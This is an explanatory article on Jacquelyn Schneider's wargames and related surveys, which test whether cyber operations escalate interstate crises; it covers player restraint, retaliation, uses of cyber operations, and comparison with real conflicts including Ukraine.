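# Jacquelyn Schneider's wargame evidence on cyber operations and crisis escalation

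## The fear of cyber escalation and how Schneider's wargames tested it

Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, influence, disrupt or damage a target. Since the early 2010s, scholars of international relations have disagreed about whether such operations push confrontations between states towards war. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, has studied the question with wargames, exercises in which people make the decisions of one or more sides in a hypothetical conflict. She concludes that cyber operations mostly do not have this effect. Players in her games hesitated to launch cyberattacks and did not retaliate for the ones they suffered. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer found in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang* (2022) that players used cyber operations mostly to shape opinion before a war and to support military force once one had begun. But teams that could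 attack the systems through which leaders control nuclear weapons usually did so once the crisis turned violent.

Schneider is a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, where she directs a programme on wargaming and crisis simulation. She was previously an assistant professor at the US Naval War College. Before becoming a scholar, she served in the Air Force for six years, in South Korea and Japan.

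### Why scholars expected trouble

*What Do We Know About Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises?* (Fischerkeller, 2022) takes its definition of a crisis from the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, who defines it by what leaders perceive. In a crisis, leaders believe that another state threatens a concrete national interest, their country's reputation or their own hold on power. They also believe that time is short and that any response other than giving in will bring a real prospect of war.

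Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict. Leaders sometimes choose it, but much of the worry about cyber operations has been about escalation that nobody chooses. Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act that the actor did not consider escalatory. Lin (2012), in *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, gives a hypothetical example in which Nation A acts to show mild displeasure, Nation B takes this for a major provocation and hits back hard, and Nation A escalates in turn because it finds the response grossly disproportionate. Accidental escalation comes from effects that nobody ordered or intended. Fischerkeller's example is an attack on the computers of a small local power grid that turns out to be connected to a much larger one.

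In *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, an interview with the cybersecurity news site The Record, Schneider recalled that people in the early 2010s feared cyberattacks would start conflicts that would not otherwise have happened, because of uncertain attribution, the timing of attacks and their relative ease. In *Crisis and Escalation in Cyberspace*, Libicki (2012) thought the United States was increasingly likely to face a crisis soon over a major cyberattack, or over the suspicion of one.

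Attribution means working out who is politically responsible for an attack. Lin thought this was less hopeless than many claimed, because investigators can combine technical clues with other intelligence. But that takes time, and Lin listed the need for a rapid response among the factors that make blaming the wrong party more likely. A third party could even stage an attack so that two other states blame each other.

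It is as hard to tell why someone broke into a network as it is to tell who did it. Lin explained that spying on a network and attacking it require the same access and exploit the same weaknesses, and differ only in the software left behind. The intruder can often replace that software remotely, so an intrusion that began as espionage can become an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, list this ambiguity among the reasons scholars had given for expecting a crisis between the United States and China to be unstable, along with the pressure on leaders to use force before the enemy could degrade their military networks.

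Access to a target is also short-lived because networks change constantly. Schneider told The Record that "something that worked two hours ago might not work" when the order comes. Leaders who hold a working attack therefore have a reason to use it early. Attack also seems easier than defense, because a defender who relies on protection alone has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. But Lin also expected access to an adversary's important systems to be difficult, which weakens this argument because those systems matter most in a crisis.

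These worries draw on a premise from the wider study of war that uncertainty breeds fear, and fear gives each side a reason to strike first. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) contrast this premise with two rival views. One holds that uncertainty makes leaders cautious, because they cannot tell whether a cyber weapon will work or how vulnerable they are themselves. The other holds that the danger is misplaced certainty, when leaders take risks because they trust a capability too much. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) divide the field into optimists and pessimists and argue that each camp is partly right. They think the useful question is how cyber capabilities escalate a conflict under particular geopolitical conditions.

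### Why wargames

Much of this quarrel is about people rather than machines, and there is very little history to settle it. Fischerkeller points out that no two nuclear-armed peers have yet used cyber operations against each other in a militarised crisis. Rivals do hack each other constantly in ordinary times, and researchers have found no correlation between that activity and escalation into crisis or war. But a version of Fischerkeller's essay for the Institute for Defense Analyses rejects the inference from everyday rivalry to crisis, since a crisis is a different condition with its own pressures. Secrecy makes matters worse. Governments classify what they do in this area, so the public cases may be a biased selection. And where a threat succeeds in deterring an attack, nothing happens that a researcher could count, as Booth and Reddie (2026) note in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*

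Wargames provide evidence that real events have not. Survey experiments do too, but Schneider and her co-authors wanted groups of people to argue over a detailed scenario for hours, as a head of state's advisers might. Scholars can run new games or study material from old ones, as Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) explain in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, and Schneider has done both.

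| | Naval War College strategic games | International Crisis Wargame |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2011–2016 | 2018–2020 |
| Players | 150–200 US government experts and senior leaders | 580 people in 115 teams, 71% of them American |
| Adversary | Different from game to game | The same fictional state each time, equal in strength |
| What players could do | Anything within national power | Write a plan, choosing from sixteen listed actions |
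| Source of comparison | Patterns across six unlike games | Random assignment to four groups |
| Schneider's part | Analysed the games afterwards | Designed and ran the games with colleagues |

The older set consists of six "free-play" games, in which players faced a crisis and could use every instrument of national power to resolve it. Schneider (2018), in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons in a Crisis*, compared how players behaved across the games. The players, the adversary and the intensity of the crisis varied from game to game, and the available cyber capabilities grew more complex as the real institutions did. In all six games, the organisers told players who had attacked them in cyberspace. Doubt about the attacker's identity therefore cannot explain any restraint they showed, but the games also did not test the fear that a state would retaliate against the wrong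 party.

Schneider worked with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer of the Naval War College on the newer set. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) presents the International Crisis Wargame as an attempt to bring the control and repetition of experiments into wargaming. A session lasts about three hours, and a facilitator runs it from a script.

The game begins with a briefing. The players govern Our State, whose neighbour is Other State. Both have advanced economies, strong armed forces, and nuclear weapons that they can deliver in three ways. Other State has stirred up an uprising in Gray Region, a semi-autonomous part of Our State where many of Other State's ethnic kin live. It now claims the region and threatens to defend it by any means, "including the nuclear option". The organisers then divide the players at random into teams of four to six, and each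 team shares out the posts of a cabinet: head of state, ministers of defence and state, and advisers on intelligence, the economy and, if there are six players, national security. The posts mainly serve to organise the discussion, and everyone receives the same information about the two countries.

Each team also gets two sheets of intelligence about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders control nuclear weapons. One sheet states whether the team has an exploit, a cyber capability that can disable the opponent's NC3. The other states whether it has a vulnerability, a weakness that lets the opponent disable its own NC3. A random draw assigns each team to one of four groups: both, exploit only, vulnerability only, or neither. Since nothing else in the scenario differs, the sheets are the likely cause of any consistent difference in behaviour between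 the groups.

The team then agrees on a response plan. On the plan form, the players describe their strategy in their own words, mark which of the sixteen actions it includes, state the outcome they want and rank their objectives. Afterwards, each player fills in a survey alone so the researchers can learn why people supported the plan and where they disagreed with it.

The facilitator then introduces a more violent scenario. Other State has invaded Our State and mobilised its nuclear forces, and is considering using them first. The players write a new plan and complete another survey. Although the story continues, the facilitator tells them that nothing they did in the earlier scenario affects this one. No opposing team responds to their moves, and no umpire decides whether their plans worked, so every team in every session faces the same situation.

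By 2023 Schneider and colleagues had reported on twelve rounds of the game in eleven settings, including Harvard, MIT, Sandia National Laboratories (a US nuclear weapons laboratory), Norway, Argentina and an online version. Some 56% of the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About 15% called themselves cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts, and 73% were men. The organisers usually billed the event simply as an "international crisis" game to avoid priming players to use cyber operations, though some advertisements mentioned new technologies. Although 580 people played, each team wrote one plan, so the evidence on what teams chose to do comes from 115 cases, or about 29 in each group, and the evidence on a rare choice can rest on a handful of plans.

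### Objections to games as evidence

The Naval War College games have a more lifelike setting but offer weaker support for any explanation of their results. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, cite Schneider's analysis of them as valuable but object that organisers almost never repeat such games with the same scenario and starting conditions. They argue that without repetition, researchers cannot draw experimental inferences or validly test statistical significance. They also distrust umpires, whose rulings cannot be replicated exactly and may introduce bias. Their own game, SIGNAL, has three fictional countries whose players react to one another under fixed rules, and thousands of people have played it. They concede that it lacks the immersion of traditional wargames and their contact with professional policymakers.

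The objection is sound about cause and effect, but the six games are still useful evidence. If players behave alike against different adversaries and in crises of different intensity, then the adversary and the intensity probably do not explain the behaviour. The comparison cannot rule out the influence of anything all six games shared, such as the host institution, the half-decade in which they were played, and the use of American officials as players.

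Analysing games afterwards is also difficult because, as Schneider observed in an interview for the Hoover Institution, modern defence games seldom leave a verbatim record. Usually only a polished report for the sponsor survives, and it tends to omit embarrassing remarks. According to a review in ISSF, a forum for scholarship on international security, Lin-Greenberg and colleagues similarly warn in their article that game design, data collection and declassification can each skew what researchers infer from archives.

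Cyber wargames have their own design problems, which Kollars and Schechter (2021) describe in the Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation*. The systems they model change quickly. Between the 2017 and 2019 runs of a Naval War College game on critical infrastructure, for example, the financial sector moved rapidly to cloud computing. Knowledge of cyber weapons is scattered among agencies, companies and hackers, so designers have no agreed figures for a weapon's effects, and a bad guess can give players too much or too little confidence in it. A scenario that focuses on cyberspace can also skew play by making it seem the only place where anything happens. Kollars and Schechter recommend staying at the level of national strategy, where the institutions involved are fairly stable, and being open about every assumption. The International Crisis Wargame, which Schechter helped to design,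 broadly follows that advice. Its designers stipulate what the exploit does instead of estimating it, so their results describe how people act when they believe such a weapon exists, whether or not any state could build one.

Wargame players may not behave as they would with real lives at stake. Schneider and colleagues cite the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled that players in Cold War games did come to treat the situation as real, or as one that could be. They also compared an online round of their game with a survey that used identical material. Of the game's players, 97.5% answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73% of the survey's respondents. This is good evidence that the players paid attention, but much weaker evidence that they felt the dread of a nuclear crisis. A related complaint is that students lack the experience of statesmen. Schneider told the Hoover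 Institution that expertise matters less the more a game concerns grand strategy, and that undergraduates play very much like experienced officials.

Nationality may matter more. In the same interview, she said that American players of every background habitually gather intelligence, perhaps try a little covert or cyber activity, and play for time. She calls this "the throat-clearing move", and some of her foreign players skip it. Because the game stops after one move and 71% of the sample is American, readers could easily mistake this habit for settled restraint. The second scenario partly guards against this mistake because it confronts the same players with an invasion.

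The designers themselves had worried that the game had only one move. They found some reassurance that teams were thinking beyond it in the response plans, many of which included "if-then" provisions for answering Other State's actions. Many players who left their exploit unused in the milder scenario also explained that they were saving it for later. Still, the provisions show only how a team expected to act, and there was no opponent to surprise it. Inadvertent escalation requires one party to act and another to misread the act, and accidental escalation requires an operation to actually go wrong. Neither can occur in a game without an opponent or an umpire. The response plans can, however, record choices that scholars believe make both more likely, such as putting nuclear forces on alert.

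## Why players held back from cyberattacks and did not retaliate for them

Schneider found that in five of the six Naval War College strategic games, players launched offensive cyber operations only after destructive attacks with conventional weapons. Players were more willing to put nuclear systems on alert than to launch cyberattacks or even use computer networks to influence opinion. They repeatedly said they held back because they feared escalation, and some worried that a cyberattack could "lead to nuclear war".

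The adversary launched large cyberattacks in all six games, some with nuclear effects in allied countries, but no US team retaliated for them. The players knew who was responsible, which Schneider thought should have primed them to retaliate. One player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically". The teams did fight with conventional weapons, but not in response to the cyberattacks.

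In the sixth game, the US team's leader followed a strategy of "escalate to dominate". The team launched cyberattacks on domestic and military targets early on, then began a large conventional offensive. Schneider concluded that a leader's personality and appetite for risk matter a great deal. Writing in 2018, she thought the Trump administration might be less restrained than the Obama administration had been. A single game is weak evidence for that, but it does show that restraint in using cyberattacks and restraint in responding to them can occur separately, since this team readily launched cyberattacks yet did not retaliate for the ones it suffered. Schneider looks for separate causes for the two.

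### Reluctance to strike

Schneider published these findings in reply to Jason Healey, who believed a report about the Obama White House documented a case of cyber deterrence. Some officials there had argued against a cyberattack because the United States would be the more vulnerable side in an exchange. Schneider doubted that this was deterrence. The players showed the same restraint whichever adversary they faced, so she inferred that it came from within the United States rather than from anything a particular adversary had done.

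This does not rule out deterrence in the ordinary sense, which can happen even if no adversary makes a special effort to deter. Players who thought American networks were badly exposed could have feared retaliation from almost any capable state. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) cite Schneider's earlier paper on the games (2017) as evidence that officers chose cyber strategies cautiously because they feared retaliation.

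Schneider suggests a similar explanation, among others. Americans see themselves as unusually vulnerable in cyberspace and overwhelmingly strong everywhere else, so they have little reason to start a cyber exchange when sanctions or military force will do. This fits the players' choice to use conventional strikes first. It fits less well with their readiness to raise the nuclear alert level, which is risky for a country that can win by other means. The six games had only American teams, so they cannot show whether a weaker state would behave differently. But restraint does not seem to require overwhelming superiority, since many players in the International Crisis Wargame, where the two states are equally strong, also left their exploit unused in the milder scenario.

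Schneider's other explanation is that Americans have extended the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, to cyberattacks. She traces this to talk of "strategic" cyber weapons and to the legacy of Cyber Command's origins under Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces. The players' talk of nuclear war supports this explanation. Their reluctance to use even information operations, which do no physical damage, also supports it, because a taboo applies to a whole class of weapon regardless of what a given attack would do.

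However, players who really equated cyber and nuclear weapons would have been outraged when an adversary broke the taboo, but these players did not retaliate. Schneider notes that this restraint in response has no parallel in the nuclear domain. The American public also shows little sign of such a taboo. Lauren Sukin's survey experiment on attitudes to military strikes randomly varied the type of weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the chance of success. Respondents favoured cyberattacks over every other type of weapon, including conventional ones, even with the other features held constant. If the taboo existed in 2011–2016, it probably belonged to the national security institutions the players came from.

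Those institutions may also have restrained players through their approval rules. Schneider told The Record that offensive cyber operations needed the president's approval under Obama, and that the Trump administration delegated more of this authority to Cyber Command. All six games took place under the older rules. Officials used to leaving decisions about cyberattacks to the president may have brought that habit into the game. This would explain why they were slow to launch cyberattacks, but not why they didn't retaliate for them by other means.

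### Reluctance to hit back

American power might also explain the lack of retaliation. The United States has the world's largest economy and strongest military, so it can absorb a serious cyberattack and still rely on its other forces. Schneider's alternative explanation would apply to any country. She suggests that virtual and unfamiliar threats do not trigger the fight-or-flight reaction that people evolved to have to older dangers. If that is right, she wrote, cyber operations are highly unlikely to cause escalation in other domains.

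She later developed this idea in her interview with The Record, calling it a hunch. She said people respond to cyberattacks with anxiety but feel no urge to respond violently. The effects are hard to grasp, and someone has to work out whether the cause was a system failure, an accident or deliberate harm. That work creates "emotional distance" and leaves room for calmer choices. This is a plausible account of real incidents, but it explains less about the Naval War College games, where nobody had to trace the attacks. The attacks' virtual character could still have created some distance in the games, but a nuclear accident in an allied country has physical effects.

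A simpler possibility is that people tolerate cyberattacks because they usually do less damage than bombs. Schneider and Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, tested this in a survey experiment, published in 2019 as *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*. A firebreak here is a line that stops a conflict from spreading to more dangerous weapons. Schneider had already set out the design in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2018), in which Americans considered an attack on a US power plant. The nine scenarios combined three means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three effects (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout). The experiment measured support for retaliatory air strikes. Because each effect appeared with each means, the researchers could compare a cyberattack with a bombing that did the same kind of harm.

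Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) report in *Responding to Uncertainty* that the public was less willing to retaliate for the cyberattack. The amount of damage therefore cannot be the whole explanation. They add that the reason is unclear, since other researchers have found similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism. Those findings are hard to reconcile with Schneider's theory that cyberattacks have a weaker emotional effect.

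Deaths seem to make the public more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that American casualties greatly increased public support for air strikes in response to a cyberattack. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel news reports of cyber and conventional terrorism. Among the cyberattacks, only lethal ones produced strong calls for military strikes. The reports made people want to retaliate by making them angry. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans' preferred response depended heavily on how much harm the attack did and who launched it.

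These results are consistent with Kreps and Schneider, because more harm can raise support for retaliation while the use of cyber means lowers it at any given level of harm. But they narrow the emotional explanation, since a cyberattack that kills people evidently can make the public angry. The British and Israeli results also suggest that people outside a superpower tolerate bloodless attacks too, although the attackers in that experiment were terrorists, not states.

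### Fischerkeller's rival reading

Fischerkeller argues that the Naval War College games give policymakers no reason to treat a cyberattack as a safe move in a crisis, though Schneider's work might suggest otherwise. He points out that players held back because they believed cyberattacks would escalate the crisis. He quotes Schneider's 2017 paper, in which she wrote that players generally viewed cyber operations as "highly escalatory".

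Fischerkeller was arguing against the idea of a cyber "off-ramp", a limited operation that lets leaders respond to a provocation without using force. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, had concluded from simulations, surveys and records of real disputes that cyber operations do offer an off-ramp. Fischerkeller replies that none of the disputes in their records includes a crisis. In their simulation, participants said whether they wanted to de-escalate before they saw any options, and the researchers had decided in advance which options counted as de-escalatory. The results therefore show what people who already want to de-escalate will choose, but not how an opponent would interpret that choice.

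Fischerkeller also objects to reversible cyber operations, which the attacker can undo. Some strategists like them because a victim that complies can return to its situation before the attack. Fischerkeller argues that reversibility signals weak commitment in a crisis. He follows Schelling, who held that the side that leaves its opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster often has the advantage in a crisis. A state that can call off its own attack keeps that chance for itself, which may tempt its opponent to push harder.

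But he uses the games selectively. He reports that players were afraid to launch cyberattacks but does not discuss their failure to retaliate for them. He presents the remark that cyber is "different psychologically" as a reason for holding back from attack, whereas Schneider quotes it to explain why players did not respond. He also describes the 2019 survey experiment as showing reluctance to escalate by cyber means. According to both Schneider's slides and Hedgecock and Sukin's summary, the experiment tested how willing people were to retaliate for a cyberattack.

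The missing fact matters because the players' reluctance to attack shows what they thought a cyberattack would provoke, while their behaviour as victims shows what it did provoke, at least among American officials. They did not retaliate at all. The players who feared nuclear war had misjudged how people like themselves would react.

Fischerkeller's practical warning still holds despite this objection. A US president considering a cyberattack during a crisis over Taiwan needs to know how Chinese leaders would interpret it, and the restraint of American teams is weak evidence about that. Fischerkeller also makes a stronger claim, that independent cyber operations in a crisis are at least as likely to cause unintended escalation as to prevent it. He bases this claim on reasoning about misperception and unpredictable effects. The games add little support, because players fearing escalation is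 not the same as escalation happening.

Schneider's position is also more limited than the off-ramp thesis. In *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (2019), she placed cyber operations with virtual effects near the bottom of the escalation ladder, alongside diplomacy and sanctions. She marked the position as uncertain for operations with violent, strategic or overt effects and for operations against nuclear command, control and communications.

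### Where tolerance ended

In July 2017 Schneider directed a game about those more harmful attacks, described in *Navy-Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game 2017* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2017). About 125 people, many of them senior figures from companies that run American infrastructure, dealt with 66 cyberattacks over two days. The organisers again told players who the attacker was, a hostile state without nuclear weapons on the first day and an extremist group on the second. The attacks ranged from purely virtual disruption to physical damage, deaths and nuclear contamination. The organisers wanted to find out when a cyberattack becomes a national security incident, which was the threshold for federal action in presidential orders at the time.

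The attacks shut the banks and the stock market on both days, yet only 7–8% of survey responses classed the attacks on finance as national security incidents, and nobody could say how large a financial loss would qualify. However, Schneider reported in *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure*, an article for War on the Rocks, that players from business and government agreed that any loss of life automatically made a cyberattack a national security incident.

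The players' actions were less clear-cut. The table gives the main actions of companies and of state and local governments, as a share of all their actions after each type of attack.

| Effect of the cyberattack | Internal measures | Public affairs | Request for emergency management | Request for retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | 53% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Physical damage | 46% | 24% | 12% | 2% |
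| Loss of life | 31% | 28% | 25% | 3% |
| Nuclear | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% |

Players sought more outside help as the harm grew, but they hardly ever asked for revenge. Schneider and colleagues found no significant difference between the responses to lethal attacks and to virtual ones. Only nuclear effects produced a distinct pattern, and the evidence for it is weak. Only one of the three comparisons behind it, the one with lethal attacks, clearly passes the usual 5% significance test, and the nuclear percentages could come from as few as four actions. The researchers likened the gap between what players said and what they did to real policy, in which leaders may call a cyberattack a national security threat, as they did after the Sony hack, but respond more mildly than they would to a bombing.

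Players considered more than the number of deaths. On the first day, attacks on chemical plants killed six people and attacks on the energy sector killed four, but more players saw the energy attacks as a national security incident because power cuts spread harm to other industries.

The table is not evidence that governments would hold back, because companies such as electricity providers do not normally ask for military action. Players representing the Defense Department and Cyber Command, by contrast, eagerly proposed both conventional and cyber retaliation, and the federal team used more conventional military power against the hostile state than against the extremists. This is the clearest exception to the pattern of 2011–2016, although the game's designers had not set out to study federal decisions. The game was also explicitly about cyberattacks, which may have led players to give them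 more weight than they would in a wider crisis.

### Threats and deniable attacks

Booth and Reddie studied restraint in terms of deterrence, using a game called Tantalus that 1,090 people played in 394 sessions. Each player chooses an action and then hears any threats other players have made. If a threat concerns the planned action, the player may change that action before it takes effect. This lets the researchers see when a player planned an attack and then abandoned it.

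When threatened, players planning a cyberattack were as likely to back down as those planning a conventional attack. This strengthens the case that fear of punishment can produce restraint in use, an explanation Schneider had played down. Yet players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack than when they faced a physical one. Booth and Reddie think players had accepted cyberattacks as inevitable. Restraint in response therefore seems to begin before an attack, when players choose not to threaten retaliation. Booth and Reddie conclude that threats work against cyberattacks and that states are neglecting them. But players chose when to make threats and may have picked cases where they expected success, so threats in other cases might have worked less well.

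Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment, published in *Security Studies* in April 2026, is a harder test of the idea that people tolerate cyberattacks. They gave 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a short account of an attack in Somalia whose casualties were four American soldiers and eight civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor. Each cadet picked one response from a list that ran from doing nothing to a physical strike on a state.

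Sukin and Hedgecock counted 40.7% of cadets as escalating after a cyberattack and 5.0% after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from their definition of escalation, which is a move from covert to overt means or from a proxy to its sponsor. A physical strike counts as escalation if it answers a cyberattack, but not if it answers an armed attack by the same group. Cadets who read about an armed attack by the Iranian army had no option that counted as escalation. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge the problem and compare the cadets' answers with random choice. For instance, 54% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, compared with the 43% expected by chance.

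Stronger evidence against a firebreak is that one-third of the cadets who read about a cyberattack wanted to answer it with physical force. In every version of the story, a majority wanted a military response, either cyber or physical. The cadets did show restraint, since they were about eight percentage points less likely to choose a physical strike on a state after a cyberattack than after an armed attack.

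The casualties probably account for much of the difference from Schneider's early games, because deaths strongly affect opinion in the other surveys. The cadets also faced a local incident rather than a crisis that might end in nuclear war, and they made their choices alone instead of debating them in a cabinet. Earlier research cited by Sukin and Hedgecock found cadets more hawkish than civilians.

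Officials who played in 2011–2016 feared that a cyberattack might lead to nuclear war, but some cadets recommended one as the cautious choice. One cadet wrote that it would "provide condemnation without excessive risk of escalation".

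## What players used cyber operations for

In *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, Schneider and colleagues tested three competing ideas about how leaders use cyber operations. The first, which they call substitution, is that leaders use them in place of other actions, such as ordering a cyberattack because it seems less risky than an air strike. Cyber operations might instead support military and diplomatic actions by making them more effective. Or they might complement those actions by doing something no existing tool can do, such as influencing or coercing an opponent in a new way.

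### How to tell the theories apart

Each theory implies a different kind of response plan. If cyber operations are substitutes for military action, teams would mark cyberattacks on the form and leave the equivalent military actions unmarked. If they are support, cyberattacks would appear in the same plans as the military actions they assist. If they are complements, teams would use them for separate aims, whether or not they also use force.

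Suppose two teams are responding to the second scenario, in which Other State has invaded. Both of these plans are invented.

| | Substitution | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on military targets | Marked | Marked |
| Air attack | Not marked | Marked |
| The team's explanation | Disable the invaders' fuel and rail systems so that they cannot advance | Shut down the invaders' radars so that bombers can reach their supply lines |
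| What the team would do without the cyberattack | Bomb the railway or let the army advance | Bomb anyway and expect to lose more aircraft |

In the substitution plan, the cyberattack replaces bombing the team might otherwise have ordered. In the support plan, it protects the team's aircraft but does not reduce the bombing, and could even increase the bombing if the team would not have risked the raid with the radars working. A complementary operation would have an aim that neither bombs nor sanctions serve. For example, the team might break into Other State's television network to show viewers that their own government had staged the uprising.

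The form does not record partial substitution. A team that bombed half as many targets because of its cyberattack would mark the same two boxes as a team that bombed all of them.

### What the teams chose

Schneider and colleagues found that teams mostly used cyber operations to shape narratives before war, as a complement to diplomacy, and to support military operations once war had escalated. *Cyber Effects in Warfare* (2024) also sorts offensive cyber operations by phase of war, from preparation before the conflict to use on the battlefield.

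Schneider and colleagues reported in a 2023 article on the same games that teams in the first scenario relied most on diplomacy and sanctions. Teams mobilised troops and fortified their defences instead of counterattacking, and they ran intelligence and information operations. One team planned to "create leverage over Other State by having a stronger narrative", blaming it for organising the riot that began the crisis. But 40% of teams also launched cyberattacks on military targets, and 30% on civilian ones.

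In the second scenario, 88% of teams used special forces, 85% launched air attacks and 78% launched maritime attacks. Cyberattacks on military and civilian targets became more common too. Teams still showed some restraint, since only 37% invaded Other State's territory in return.

Few teams could have replaced bombing entirely with cyberattacks once the war had begun. According to *Appendix A* of the 2023 article, 115 teams played the first scenario and 97 played the second. About 15 of those 97 teams did not use air attacks. Even if all 15 launched cyberattacks, the share that replaced bombing entirely would be at most about 15%.

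Cyber operations in the first scenario are harder to classify. About 46 teams launched cyberattacks on military targets when most teams were avoiding force. Some of these attacks may have supported special forces, which a fair number of plans included. But there were few other military operations to support, and damaging a military network is an odd way to shape a narrative. Some teams may well have been substituting cyberattacks for strikes they considered too dangerous.

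The finding about narratives also depends on counting information operations as cyber operations. A government can use a press conference to blame its neighbour for a riot, without accessing any computer network.

The frequencies help to explain the 2022 article, but they cannot corroborate it, because both articles draw on the International Crisis Wargame. The Hoover Institution lists the 2022 article as a publication from that series, and the article's 500 or more players must largely be among the 580 in the 2023 article. If something in the game's design pushed teams towards using cyber operations for support, it affected the results in both articles.

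More independent evidence comes from a separate wargame study, summarised in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). Players in a crisis were more likely to use military, economic or diplomatic measures before they turned to cyber ones. This is some evidence against substitution, because players who saw cyberattacks as a milder replacement for force should have tried them first. Authoritarian regimes escalated to cyber measures 35% of the time, compared with 18% for democracies, so a figure from one set of players may not apply to every kind of state.

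### What "little influence on violence" can mean

Schneider and colleagues also concluded that cyber operations had little influence on the overall violence of the crises. The game has no opponent or umpire, so this can only refer to the violence that teams themselves planned. The game doesn't measure how a cyberattack could increase violence by provoking its victim or by making a military operation deadlier.

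The organisers randomly decided which teams had an exploit against NC3, but every team could launch cyberattacks on other targets. Because no group played without that option, the experiment can't show how having it affected even the violence that teams planned. Plans did become much more violent in the second scenario, but Other State had invaded by then, which is enough to explain the increase.

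The games are evidence against the fear that leaders who have cyberattacks available will use them and end up at war. Every team in the first scenario could launch cyberattacks, and many did, but most teams did not go on to use much military force. The NC3 exploit is a partial exception, because it encouraged teams to plan attacks on Other State's nuclear forces.

### Why these players attacked earlier

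In five of the six Naval War College strategic games, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. Many players of the International Crisis Wargame launched them before that point.

Chance may account for part of the difference. If each US team in the older games had a 40% chance of launching an early cyberattack, there was a 23% chance that no more than one team in six games would do so. The share of early attackers in the newer game could be higher than 40%, because some teams may have attacked only civilian targets. A higher share would make chance a less likely explanation.

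The players were also different. The older games used American officials, but only 27% of players in the newer series had government experience. That series began in 2018, when the Trump administration was relaxing the approval rules that may have restrained those officials.

The fictional setting removed some reasons for caution. Officials playing the United States could think of the American banks and power grids an enemy might attack in return, but players governing the fictional Our State had no such knowledge of their country. They also lacked the overwhelming military superiority that, in Schneider's view, gives Americans little reason to start a cyber exchange.

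However, the players' own predictions do not fit that last explanation. When Schneider and colleagues asked how plans would change if Other State were stronger or weaker, at least 40% of respondents in each case expected to do more in cyberspace. Those who expected this against a weaker opponent evidently did not think superiority would make cyber operations unnecessary. But these were survey answers, and nobody played the game with unequal states.

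The form probably encouraged cyberattacks. In the older games, players had to think of a cyberattack and persuade their colleagues to use it. In the newer one, they could select it from a printed list of sixteen actions. Every team had also just read two sheets about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, even when the sheets said that neither side could carry one out. The list may have turned a vague willingness to use cyberattacks into a recorded decision, though it did not make teams choose every action, since none launched a nuclear attack in the first scenario.

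Nobody has separated these explanations. That would require giving similar players the same crisis with and without the printed list, or having American officials play both the United States and a fictional state. Until someone does this, the 40% figure is better evidence of how teams combine cyberattacks with other actions than of how soon a real government would launch one.

### Comparison with real conflicts

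Political scientists Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke reached a different conclusion by studying the historical record. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022) describes their analysis of rival states' cyber and conventional campaigns between 2000 and 2010. They found that states mostly used the two independently. They use "complement" to mean roughly what Schneider means by support. In her terms, they found little systematic evidence of either substitution or support.

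Schneider found that players used cyber operations to shape narratives. This fits the argument that cyber and conventional operations suit different aims. Cyber operations are good for gathering intelligence, stealing technology and swaying opinion, but a state that wants territory still has to send soldiers across the border.

Kostyuk and Gartzke's other reason, the difficulty of coordination, may explain why the games and the historical record differ on how often cyber operations support conventional attacks. Attackers need time to find a weakness in a network and have to start again after exploiting it, whereas a gun crew can keep firing as long as it has shells. Players in the International Crisis Wargame could order a cyberattack to accompany an air raid without having prepared for it. Their response plans therefore show what leaders would like cyber operations to do, which may be more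 than armed forces managed in the historical record. That record is also old, and Kostyuk and Gartzke thought support might become more common if armies learned to coordinate better, though they mostly expected future wars to follow the same pattern.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a more recent test, and Kostyuk and Gartzke describe a series of cyberattacks in the weeks before it. Hackers defaced 70 Ukrainian websites in January, and Microsoft discovered destructive software on government computers two days later. In February, attacks disrupted Ukraine's largest commercial bank, which restored its services within hours. None of these attacks did enough damage to replace an invasion.

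On the day of the invasion, an attack took down large parts of the KA-SAT satellite network, which Ukraine's military relied on heavily. It also disconnected thousands of wind turbines in Germany. A cyberattack in late March cut the connectivity of Ukrtelecom, a national internet provider, to 13% of its pre-war level, but the company soon resumed normal service. Hackers also broke into local government websites to spread false news that Kyiv had surrendered.

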